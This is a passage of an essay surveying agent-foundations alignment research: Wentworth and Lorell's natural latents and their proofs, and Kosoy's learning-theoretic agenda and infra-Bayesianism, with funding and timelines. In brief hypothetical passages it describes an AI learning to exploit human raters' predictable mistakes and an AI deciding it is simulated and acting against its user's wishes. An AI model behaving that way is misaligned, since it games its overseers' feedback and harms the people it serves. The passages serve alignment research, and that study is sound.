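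Wentworth accepted most of this. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made one of the claims, and that he had spent the previous month or two working on representation and finite systems. He defended his informal style by arguing that a full proof in the wrong setting is wasted effort, and thought academics spend too much time making their work defensible. One of the three critics agreed about academics but thought more precision would have led Wentworth to true results faster.

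These reviews are stronger evidence than the ones Open Philanthropy collected in 2016. Some of the 2016 reviewers couldn't see why anyone would care about the results. Soares, however, had pursued the same goal as Wentworth, and Chan, Lang and Jenner checked their understanding with Wentworth. But Soares was, on balance, enthusiastic about the direction of the research. He thought someone could plausibly repair the theorem, and Wentworth's next idea dealt with the finite case.

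### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents in late 2023. A latent is a variable in a mind's model that the mind doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a latent. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, neither part gives you any information about the other, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
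- Redundancy: you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it in either of two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart, and once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one chunk won't help you predict the motion in the other.

The point of the new definition was that the conditions don't have to hold exactly. For mediation, the error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information the parts still share once you know $\Lambda$. For redundancy, the error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after you see one part. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.

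The main result in *Natural Latents* is a guarantee about translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may think about them in completely different terms. If Alice uses a natural latent $A$, and Bob uses any latent $B$ that meets the mediation condition, then $B$ always determines $A$. The reasoning is short in the exact case.

1. Fix any value of $B$. Given that value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
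2. Alice can compute $A$ as $f_1(X_1)$ or as $f_2(X_2)$, and the two answers always agree. Since Bob makes the same predictions about the two parts, they always agree in Bob's model too.
3. So, given the value of $B$, the two answers are independent of each other and also always equal. That is possible only if they never vary.
4. Each value of $B$ therefore goes with a single value of $A$.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. If Bob's latent is natural too, each of them can work out the other's latent from their own.

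Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use all of $X_1$ as his latent, which trivially meets the mediation condition. For the guarantee to hold in that case, he must be able to compute Alice's latent from $X_1$ alone. He could also use all of $X_2$, so he must be able to compute her latent from $X_2$ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

### A biased coin

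Suppose a coin with an unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only roughly, because each half gives only an estimate of the bias. For a nearly fair coin, the share of heads in 500 flips is typically off by about $0.5/\sqrt{500}\approx 0.022$, so the two estimates typically differ by about 0.03.

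No finite number of flips reveals the exact bias, so a latent that you can recover from either half has to be a rounded version of it. If you round coarsely, the two halves will nearly always give the same figure, but they won't be independent given that figure, because each half still contains information about where in the range the bias lies. If you round finely, the halves will be nearly independent but will often give different figures.

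Wentworth and Lorell worked through an example with very coarse rounding, to either "mostly heads" or "mostly tails". Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. After seeing the second batch, she has an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which are about 6% of all coins. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

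That example illustrates the theorem, but the majority isn't itself a natural latent. A batch with 90% heads suggests that the next batch will also have about 90% heads, and "mostly heads" doesn't include the percentage.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The result concerns information and ignores how hard it is to extract. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised this objection to the earlier theorems, using the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob scrambled the value of a latent with such a function, the scrambled version would still determine Alice's latent, but Alice couldn't recover her latent from it in practice. An AI's concepts could likewise determine all of ours and still be unreadable to us. Wentworth agreed with the objection in 2023 and hasn't solved the problem since.

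The theorem also starts from an agreed division of the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. You can then tell from either particle's position which side both are on, so the side is redundant information. The redundancy disappears if a physicist instead describes the particles by their center of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth answered that physics is local, which strongly favors dividing the world into patches of space. One of the critics replied that physicists use the center of mass all the time. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two minds can agree on some division.

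It is also unclear how the theory covers a concept like "three". One LessWrong commenter gave the example of a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, and noted that you can't work out "three" from any one of them. You might recover it from many different sets of three things, but a mind can count any three objects, however unrelated. This matters because many concepts that alignment researchers want to define, such as "agent" and "optimizer", seem closer to "three" than to the temperature of a gas.

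These gaps limit how much the guarantee could help with safety. If an AI predicts the relevant parts of the world as well as people do and has a latent that mediates between those parts, an engineer could use the guarantee to conclude that a concept must be somewhere in the AI's model, but would still have to find it.

### A proof that failed, and its replacement

*Natural Latents* does not use the looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent. For these latents, redundancy means only that once you have seen one part, the other gives you almost no more information about the latent. Suppose the same room temperatures cause a mirror to fog and your skin to get goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, your skin gives you no more information about the temperature, though you still don't know exactly what it is. A strict, or "deterministic", latent would be whether the room is at one of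 those temperatures.

Loose latents are easier to find in data, but strict ones are easier to prove things about. Wentworth and Lorell offered \$500 for a proof that whenever a loose latent exists, so does a strict one that is nearly as good. Four months later, they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors at most about nine times as large for the strict latent. They said the problem had held up most of their work and that they expected to base nearly everything they did next on the result.

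Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof instead. After about 20 hours they found that one step didn't work. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* gives counterexamples in which the error from that step has no limit. Nobody could repair the step. Harwood and Gillen still thought the theorem was true, because in an extensive computer search of small cases the best strict latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best loose one.

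In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that, for any two parts of the world, some strict latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best loose one. AI models wrote the proof over about a month, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Other people, also using AI models, soon lowered the factor from 1,771 to 698 and then to 96, extended the theorem to any number of parts, and showed that the factor can't be lower than about 1.95. An AI model also found a counterexample to a stronger version, which required the strict latent's mediation error to be no larger than the loose one's.

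The size of the factor matters a lot in practice. If a loose latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that some strict latent has an error below about 1.8 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. A factor of 96 lowers the bound to about 0.1 bits, and a factor of 2 would lower it to 0.002 bits.

Lorell did not write the proof out in ordinary language, and joked that it was unfit for human company. He expected a simpler proof to follow, and hoped for one that shows how to construct the strict latent. The program aims to make people less confused, so a theorem that nobody understands provides only part of what was missing. The translation guarantee never depended on the result, and one of the people who improved it doubted that it was particularly important for natural abstractions compared with other open problems.

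The failure of the 2025 proof supports Soares's complaint that Wentworth builds too eagerly on results that don't hold up. It also supports the case for working in public, since outsiders found the error because they could read the proof, and nobody outside MIRI could have read the work of the 2017 program.

### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

The hypothesis is a claim about actual minds, so experiments should be able to test it. The evidence from neural networks is mixed.

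Image classifiers trained separately often develop similar internal circuits. Researchers found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Wentworth and Lorell also cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. They add that engineers can often merge two networks into one that works.

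On the other side, an early study by Li and colleagues found features that appeared in one network but not in another of the same kind. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT several times and found that the copies handled unfamiliar examples differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda taught networks a task from abstract algebra and found that they learned different representations, even when the networks had the same design and saw the same data in the same order.

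None of these studies tested for natural latents. The experiments that found evidence against convergence also used narrow tasks or looked at fine details, and Wentworth could say that natural concepts are coarser. But the hypothesis is usually stated about "many" or "most" minds, which is a weakness because its defenders can treat any two minds that disagree as exceptions. One critic made this complaint, and another asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. A sharper version would predict that two specific kinds of mind will both have a particular concept.

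### Whether human values are natural concepts

Wentworth never expected natural abstractions to make alignment automatic. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he repeated an estimate that developers had about a 10% chance of getting an aligned AI just by rewarding good behavior and fixing problems as they came up. He thought the AI would probably have the right concepts. But the people who rate its behavior make predictable mistakes, and an AI that learned exactly what earns a high rating would learn to exploit those mistakes.

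A reader of the 2025 plan objected that the AI may not have the right concepts either. The reader argued that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural only for minds built like ours, and that what people will come to value as they learn more and think harder also depends on how human minds work. An AI with a different design would have to aim at an indirect description, such as "what people would want if they knew more". The reader doubted that an AI would form such a concept unless someone taught it, and found it hard to see how anyone would point the AI's search at the concept even if it did.

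Soares had a similar worry. He suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind pays attention to would depend on its design, training and goals.

The objection is strongest against making human values the goal. An AI that deals with people has to predict them, so it will need some model of love and humor. But a model good enough for prediction may not match the concept people would want the AI to optimize. Researchers might do better with a more modest goal, and Wentworth's plan postpones choosing one until they have seen which concepts the AI has.

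Another reader thought the retargeting step was the weak point, because no small edit could replace values that run messily through a whole mind. A third reader answered that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, almost as well as for their own, so the ability to plan must be fairly separate from the goals, at least for short periods. The second reader was inclined to accept this for short periods but not for long ones, and gave the example of a clever person who will spend 50 years alone on an island with plenty of supplies. The second reader asked whether a small change to that person's brain could make them spend much of the time on one particular problem in number theory. To solve the problem, the person would have to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing, and would sooner or later ask why they are working on this one. The second reader thought it would be very hard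 to remove that question without damaging the ability to do research.

An AI might be easier to edit than a person, but the plan works only if the new goal lasts while the system learns and perhaps rewrites itself, which is the tiling problem again.

### How far behind schedule

Wentworth publishes an update on his plan around the end of each year, so his expectations are better documented than those of most theorists. At the end of 2024 he wrote that he and Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel "basically on track". He thought that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and he considered another gain of that size difficult but plausible, especially if experiments began to give them regular feedback.

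Wentworth didn't define "on track". In the same update, he thought AI that could improve itself was somewhat more likely than not to be about ten years away, and otherwise two to three. If "on track" meant finishing in ten years, the work would take 30 to 40 years at the 2024 pace. On that reading, his view of the schedule was not far from the one MIRI's leaders had announced six months earlier, but he drew the opposite conclusion and kept going. He also expected an AI winter, a slump in progress and funding, if the longer estimate was right. No winter came, and in 2026 AI models proved the theorem that he and Lorell had failed to prove the year before.

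A product had been the best hope for regular feedback. In late 2023 and early 2024 the two spent three to four months on an image editor that would let users change a picture by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. They tried the easiest method at every step, hoping that it would work or that they would learn something if it failed. It worked badly and they learned very little, and Wentworth came to see the project as "a pretty major mistake". He had reported good results from an earlier test on a small network trained on handwritten digits, but later said that the two experiments had worked about equally well. He had expected more from the editor, such as being able to move one person's head, whereas in the earlier test he had counted any natural-looking change as a success.

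They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid flow. Engineers who simulate fluids have to choose by hand which details to keep at each scale, and a good theory of abstraction should determine the choice for them. By the end of 2024 the work had produced nothing notable.

A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and that finding the next one was "wide open". He also listed what the theory still lacks.

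- It indicates which information a mind should keep, but very little about the form in which to keep it.
- It may pick out the right variables, such as temperature and pressure, but not the laws that connect them.
- It offers no efficient way to go from a summary back to a realistic example of the details.
- It doesn't explain why people so often draw high-level descriptions as boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram.

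The reader who doubted that love is a natural concept also thought this was too little progress for Wentworth, who had recently needed only a three- or fourfold speed-up. They accused him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and suggested studying many particular words first. Another reader said that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy, because both involve a great many separate ideas. That may be right about human concepts as a whole, but it is less convincing about the narrower question of which information different minds must share, because the translation guarantee gives a general, though limited, answer to that question.

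Progress is also slow because few people do this work. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it. It names Sam Eisenstat, who has a related theory of concepts called condensation, as one of them. In 2024 Wentworth gave up hope that the wider field would soon agree on a shared approach and make faster progress, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

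Wentworth now divides the remaining work into two parts. In one, researchers start from physical systems, as in the gas example, and in the other they start from trained networks and study how patterns in the world end up inside them. He understands the second part less well and expects it to need singular learning theory or something like it. A commenter on the 2025 update warned that the basic version of that theory describes a learner that can compare every possible setting of the network at once. Real training changes a network a little at a time, so it may never reach a concept that becomes useful only when a thousand pieces are in place. A reader of the 2023 critique had already said that the research needed more learning theory. If the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, researchers have to work out which abstractions a mind can learn from limited data and computing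 power.

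## The learning-theoretic agenda, 2018 to 2026

Vanessa Kosoy first described her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. It is an attempt to build a theory of agents on the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a program needs to do well in an unfamiliar environment. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) gives the goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, good enough to prove that a particular AI design is aligned.

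Any such proof would rest on assumptions. Kosoy compares it to a proof in cryptography, which doesn't protect a user who picks their birthday as a password. But with a proof, engineers could concentrate on checking the assumptions instead of trusting a long chain of informal arguments in which any step might be wrong. She also expects, as MIRI's researchers do, that clearer concepts will help people who never calculate anything with them.

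Kosoy wants the theory to cover every important aspect of agency. She argues that if nobody understands some aspect, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI, and an AI with it is probably unaligned, because few possible AIs are aligned. This standard is very demanding. People safely use many things they only partly understand, though they can usually recover from a few failures while they learn.

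### How the agenda differs from MIRI's work

Kosoy began this research in her free time while working in the software industry. She posted ideas on LessWrong, and MIRI invited her to workshops and eventually offered to pay her. Filan (2021) introduced her to podcast listeners as a MIRI research associate. MIRI had praised some of her work the year before, but the agenda was her own. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she said she had taken no part in MIRI's turn toward policy.

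The tiling agents that MIRI studied in 2013 act only on what they can prove. Kosoy's agents learn from experience, and her theorems are about how well they reach their goals. She finds logical induction incomplete because it guarantees good beliefs but not good outcomes. It also learns from theorems that arrive in a fixed order, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient, and she would rather have an agent choose which computations to run. She also shares the complaint that logical induction, unlike her own results, doesn't specify when its guarantees take effect.

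### Regret, traps and missing worlds

Regret is the amount an agent loses by not knowing from the start what kind of environment it is in. Let $V^*$ be the best average reward per round that it could get if it knew, and let $r_t$ be its reward in round $t$. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance events. The agent is learning if its regret grows more slowly than $T$. For example, an agent whose regret is $\sqrt{T}$ has lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. After a million rounds it has lost only 0.001 per round.

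A useful bound on regret has to hold in every environment on the agent's list of hypotheses, and for some lists no such bound exists. Suppose the agent has two buttons, and its first press determines its reward in every later round. In one environment, the left button brings a reward each round and the right button brings nothing. In another, the buttons are reversed. Whichever button the agent presses first, it might lose all future reward, with no way to recover. Kosoy calls irreversible mistakes like this traps. Standard regret bounds hold only if there are no traps, which is a big gap for AI safety because the mistakes people fear most can't be undone.

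Even without traps, learning can take too long. If the only reward is for typing a 20-bit password, an agent needs about half a million guesses on average, even though the rules fit in a sentence. Kosoy concludes that the theory has to separate patterns, which an agent can learn, from random facts that it can only guess.

Most guarantees also require the true environment to be on the agent's list. When it is missing, the problem is "non-realizable". Kosoy thinks this is the normal situation for an agent in the real world, which is too big to model completely. The world also contains other agents. If Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, her simulation never ends. Kosoy sees Newcomb's problem as another example, because an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent.

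### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Appel, who writes as Diffractor, presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The two had worked together for five months, starting with a plan to tidy up Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models.

For example, an agent might observe a stream of 1,000 bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1. The odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to represent. Before each bit, the agent can bet \$1 at even odds on 0 or 1, or pass. It sees the bit whether or not it bets.

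An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the stream. Suppose it has only two, "every bit is 1" and "every bit is a fair coin flip". The first 0 in an odd-numbered position rules out "every bit is 1", so the agent becomes sure that it is watching coin flips and sees no reason to bet. It has discarded the correct rule for the even bits because the same hypothesis contained a wrong rule for the odd ones.

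A richer list of hypotheses helps a lot. Kosoy cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who showed that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict the computable part of a stream even when the whole stream is uncomputable. Such an agent would win its bets on the even bits. But it would also assign a probability to each odd bit and bet whenever one value seemed likelier than the other. If the odd bits came from somebody who could predict its bets, it could lose all 500 bets on them and finish with nothing.

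An infra-Bayesian agent deals with the stream as follows.

1. Its hypothesis is a set $K$ of probability distributions, containing every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 1. Anything at all may happen to the odd bits. The set is convex, which means that a weighted average of two distributions in $K$ is also in $K$. Such a set is called a credal set.
2. For each policy $\pi$, meaning a complete plan for when and how to bet, the agent finds the distribution in $K$ under which the policy earns least on average.
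3. It chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in K}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility, here its total winnings.

If the agent bets on 1 at every even bit and passes on every odd one, it wins \$500 whatever the odd bits are. No policy can guarantee more, because one of the distributions in $K$ makes the odd bits fair coin flips, and bets on them then gain nothing on average. An agent that also bet on 1 at every odd bit would risk finishing with nothing, since those bits might all be 0.

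Kosoy describes the calculation as a game against an opponent named Murphy, who picks the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows. Planning against Murphy keeps the agent's reward from depending on things it can't model, and doesn't require the agent to believe that the world is hostile.

The agent can also learn which hypothesis is true. Suppose it starts with two, one in which the even bits are all 1 and one in which they are all 0. It can pass on the first even bit, see which hypothesis is right, and win its bets on the other 499 even bits. Infra-Bayesian regret compares this \$499 with the \$500 the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis, so the regret is \$1. Ordinary regret would compare it with the \$1,000 the agent could have won if it had known every bit. The agent can't be expected to meet that standard, because it has no way to learn the odd bits.

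### Sticking to a plan

Beliefs of this kind are tricky to update. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win \$90. If it isn't, they tell you so, and you win \$90 if you correctly guess whether it is red or black.

Before the draw, planning to guess black is the safer choice. You would win on black or yellow, which together make up exactly 60 of the 90 balls, so the plan is worth \$60. Planning to guess red is worth only \$30 if there are no yellow balls.

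Now you hear that the ball isn't yellow. The obvious way to update is to condition each possible distribution on this news. The chance of red is then at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero, because the urn might contain no black balls. Red now looks safer, so you would abandon your plan, even though you knew all along that you might hear this.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents the reversal by still counting what you would have won in the cases that the news ruled out. With $k$ black balls, the yellow ones add $60-k$ dollars to the value of either plan. Guessing black is worth $k+(60-k)=60$ dollars for every $k$. Guessing red is worth $30+(60-k)$, which can be as low as 30, so you still guess black. According to Kosoy, the rule is equivalent to an older one by Gilboa and Schmeidler, but she and Appel expressed it in different mathematics.

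The framework also gives a good answer to Newcomb's problem. The agent compares whole policies, and a hypothesis can pair each policy with a different set of distributions. With a perfect predictor, the closed box contains \$1 million in every distribution paired with taking only that box and is empty in every distribution paired with taking both, so the agent takes only the closed box.

### From bandits to a fast algorithm

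By 2023, Kosoy and Appel had the update rule, the treatment of Newcomb's problem and many results about the mathematical objects involved, but far fewer results on how fast an agent could learn. Kosoy began work on that question with bandits, which are learning problems like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Bandits are the simplest problems in which an agent has to act, because its actions don't change the machines.

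*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studies bandit problems in which each machine has an unknown credal set. In every round the agent picks a machine, and an adversary picks any distribution from that machine's set. For a large class of these problems, Kosoy found a method whose regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$. She wrote that the thesis made her more confident that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach.

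In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds for a more general kind of decision problem. They extended the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard a class of problems is to learn, which is nearly universal in the theory of agents that learn over repeated episodes. Kosoy reported that the extension has important connections to logical induction, so the two approaches may be parts of one theory.

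The bandit thesis bounded how much an agent loses while learning, but not how much computing time it needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) identifies a special case in which a fast algorithm also achieves regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. In this case, the agent's options and the outcomes are points inside balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and the unknown hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy.

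Their simpler warm-up method shows the main idea.

1. The agent keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible, and starts with a narrow one.
2. It chooses the option with the best worst case under this guess. The worst case tends to look better than it really is, because the guess leaves out possibilities that the agent hasn't seen.
3. It plays that option $n$ times and averages the outcomes, which reduces the random noise to about $1/\sqrt{n}$.
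4. If the average falls outside the guess, the agent widens the guess to include it. Otherwise it leaves the guess alone.

In each block of $n$ rounds, either the option yields about as much reward as the agent expected or the agent learns something. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the agent has to widen its guess only about $\log n$ times. The regret over $T$ rounds is roughly $n + T/\sqrt{n}$, or about $T^{2/3}$ when $n=T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, and their better method reduces it to about 1,000. The agent never has to learn about bad outcomes that the adversary could cause but doesn't.

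No method can do much better than $\sqrt{T}$ here, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it. Planning for the worst case therefore doesn't make learning much slower as $T$ grows. But the fast algorithm works only for a narrow class of problems. Kosoy and Pathak show that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems that have no known one.

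This is probably the sort of progress to expect. A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* complained that many problems in agent foundations are ill-defined or intractable, especially those that require proofs about arbitrary programs, and added that mathematicians make progress in such fields by finding areas with enough structure. Kosoy and Pathak found such an area, but it is far from the problem of an agent in the physical world, where its actions change what it can do later.

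Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) have now built an infra-Bayesian agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent stores only the corners of its set of beliefs, as one can store a polygon by listing its corners. It chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, and it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment with uncertainty that it couldn't put probabilities on. The lower regret isn't surprising, since the agent is designed to do well in the worst case. The main advance is that people can now run the mathematics on a computer, though so far only on small problems in which the environment has no changing state.

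### What is still missing

The largest missing piece is what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior, which would be a list of hypotheses that is rich enough for the real world, favors simple hypotheses, and lets an agent learn and plan in a reasonable time. AIXI's list is rich enough but includes programs that never halt, while the lists researchers know how to handle are too limited. Kosoy thinks the answer will exploit the fact that the world is made of parts, and she has several candidate languages for describing it that way. Around the end of 2024 she called the problem "still very much open".

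How an agent should handle traps is also an open problem. One proposal is to start from actions known to be safe and use what the agent learns from them to find other safe actions. Another is to let the agent run programs internally before it acts, since most computations do no lasting harm. Kosoy considered the second idea increasingly important but had not yet analyzed it in depth.

Some attempts have failed. In *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, researchers in a training program tried several ways to give precise meanings to a logic that Kosoy had proposed, and none worked. Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's behavior nearly determines its goals. This was false as stated, although a different version may be true. The conjecture matters because she hopes to build an AI that works out what people want from what they do.

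### Physicalism and the value of computations

AIXI's hypotheses are about its own actions and observations. Kosoy points out that science doesn't work this way. Physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields, and the same laws would be extremely complicated if written as equations for the colors that reach somebody's retina.

An agent whose model of the universe centers on itself may also reach strange conclusions. If an AI is so influential that somebody elsewhere would have a motive to simulate it, it might decide that it is probably inside such a simulation and act to please whoever is running it. Its less influential user has no reason to draw the same conclusion and would be horrified by what the AI did.

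In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy published in 2021, hypotheses describe which computations the universe is running, and the agent is one of those computations, with no privileged position. If Alice watches Bob closely, a simulation meant to fool her has to include him, so both should consider it about equally likely that they are in such a simulation. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar starting beliefs and mostly the same evidence will come to agree.

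The framework allows an agent to value the running of a computation but not to count it as bad, a requirement Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. If suffering is a kind of computation, such an agent could not want fewer suffering minds to exist, though it could want more happy ones. Few people have values like that. In 2023 Kosoy called the principle "bizarre" and had only "wildly speculative" explanations for it. She later described it as by far the framework's biggest problem and said she had a proposed solution, which she had only summarized briefly.

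The requirement matters because Kosoy's plan for an aligned AI, Physicalist Superimitation, depends on the framework. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would

1. find the computations that are agents,
2. pick out its user by cause and effect, for example as the one agent that reads the AI's screen and sits in front of its camera when it is first switched on,
3. infer what the user wants from the computation that the user is, including thoughts as well as outward behavior, and
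4. choose the policy that best serves those wants, averaged over the hypotheses.

The AI would use only the user's past from before the AI had any influence, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants. But it would ignore the user's wish to avoid certain computations. Kosoy suggests that this might do little harm, because the AI would have no strong reason to run those computations.

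The plan is informal, and Kosoy thinks the case for the general theory is much stronger than the case for this use of it. She is also fairly pessimistic about plans based on corrigibility, such as Harms's at MIRI, because she doubts that corrigibility is a natural enough concept to define.

### A small laboratory and its funders

Kosoy now leads a research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which began with only her and Appel. She says she is also director of AI research at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, and a doctoral student at the Technion, and that she does the same research in all three roles.

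In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application, Kosoy reported that the work had cost about \$400,000 over the previous year. The money came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. So MIRI kept funding some foundational work after its leaders had turned to policy. The \$16 million that MIRI expected to hold at the end of 2024 would have paid for the whole group for 40 years at that rate.

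ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program, lists Kosoy's project among the theoretical work it funds but doesn't give the amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended \$140,000 for CORAL. A panel of six evaluators that included Soares and Bourgon recommended \$47,000 of this, though the fund didn't publish their individual votes. Lightspeed Grants had earlier given ALTER \$316,900 for the agenda, according to the forum page *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*.

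The application was for a year's salary for a third researcher, and it raised nothing. CORAL seems to have grown anyway, since Vinayak Pathak lists it as an affiliation on the October 2026 paper.

### Kosoy's case for continuing

Kosoy, who would use a halt in AI development to work on theory, told Petillo that a successful policy to delay AI would only buy time, "and then the question is: buying us time for what?" Six months later, MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, and some commenters asked much the same question.

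She also expected to have more time than MIRI's leaders did. In the same interview she called the view that AGI was ten years away or less "a little extreme", and thought AI that threatened human survival was still "multiple decades" away. She said this was the only reason she was less pessimistic than others at MIRI.

She has been less definite about how long the theory will take. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that it would lead to a solution but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours people had put in, and no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole effort, but most of the work was still ahead. She ended with "See you all in 2028" and a footnote, "I hope...".

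Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment program doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her agenda is an exception, and listed dozens of problems that people could work on at the same time. If she is right, the deadline argument is weaker for her agenda than for MIRI's, because money could pay for more researchers, who could finish the theory sooner. Around the end of 2024, she wrote that a shortage of competent researchers was still holding the work back.

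Her forecast that dangerous AI was decades away looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2023. She based it partly on what language models couldn't yet do, and by 2026 mathematicians were reporting that amateurs could get AI models to prove career-defining theorems. She worries most about a different ability, making long-term plans in the physical world. But if dangerous AI is close, her case depends on a halt to AI development or on much faster research. One reader of her 2023 post thought the problems she had listed might be among the main ones for automated researchers to solve.

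### Caution, neural networks and a shortage of readers

An agent that plans for the worst may miss good opportunities. In the stream of bits, suppose each odd bit has at least a 60% chance of being 1, whatever came before. An agent that passes on all the odd bits gives up \$100 on average. But "at least 60%" is a partial hypothesis, and an agent that has it on its list can learn that it is true, which raises the amount the agent can count on to nearly \$600. In general, a regret bound holds for every true hypothesis on the list, so the agent eventually does almost as well as the most favorable of them allows, and it is cautious only about what its hypotheses leave open.

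This answer works well when experiments carry little risk, but much less well when there are traps. If the agent can't rule out a distribution under which a new medicine is deadly, it may never try the medicine and so never learn that it is safe. It is also fair to ask why an agent should consider only the worst case when it could give some weight to better ones. Kosoy and Pathak cite earlier work that derives the worst-case rule from natural assumptions about preferences. Kosoy has conjectured a similar result for infra-Bayesianism, and she thinks such a result would ease most of the doubts.

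The guarantees also don't apply to neural networks, let alone to the language models that AI companies sell. Kosoy accepts this. Nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works. She leaves that question to others, partly because academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more powerful. She sees three ways her theory could still be useful.

- Somebody may develop a theory of deep learning that fits together with hers.
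- Her theory may lead to new learning algorithms that replace neural networks.
- Engineers may design practical systems by analogy with idealized ones that they understand. Deep Q-learning, a method for training networks to act, came about in this way from a simpler algorithm with a proper theory.

The third is the least demanding and offers the least assurance, because a proof about the idealized system needn't hold for the practical one. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, asks for guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware companies use for their largest models, so that alignment proofs apply to real systems. It cites two of Kosoy's candidate languages as possible starting points. This gives her approach some recognition, but the institute listed the question among those on which it knew of no earlier work.

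Few people can check the mathematics. The original 2020 sequence is long and, according to a note now on it, uses obsolete notation. The note directs beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Kosoy has recorded lectures, published a *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* and taken on students through several training programs. Her move into universities has probably helped more, because any specialist in learning theory can follow the form of the bandit papers. For their paper, Aryal and 14 colleagues had to understand the definitions well enough to program them, and they published their code.

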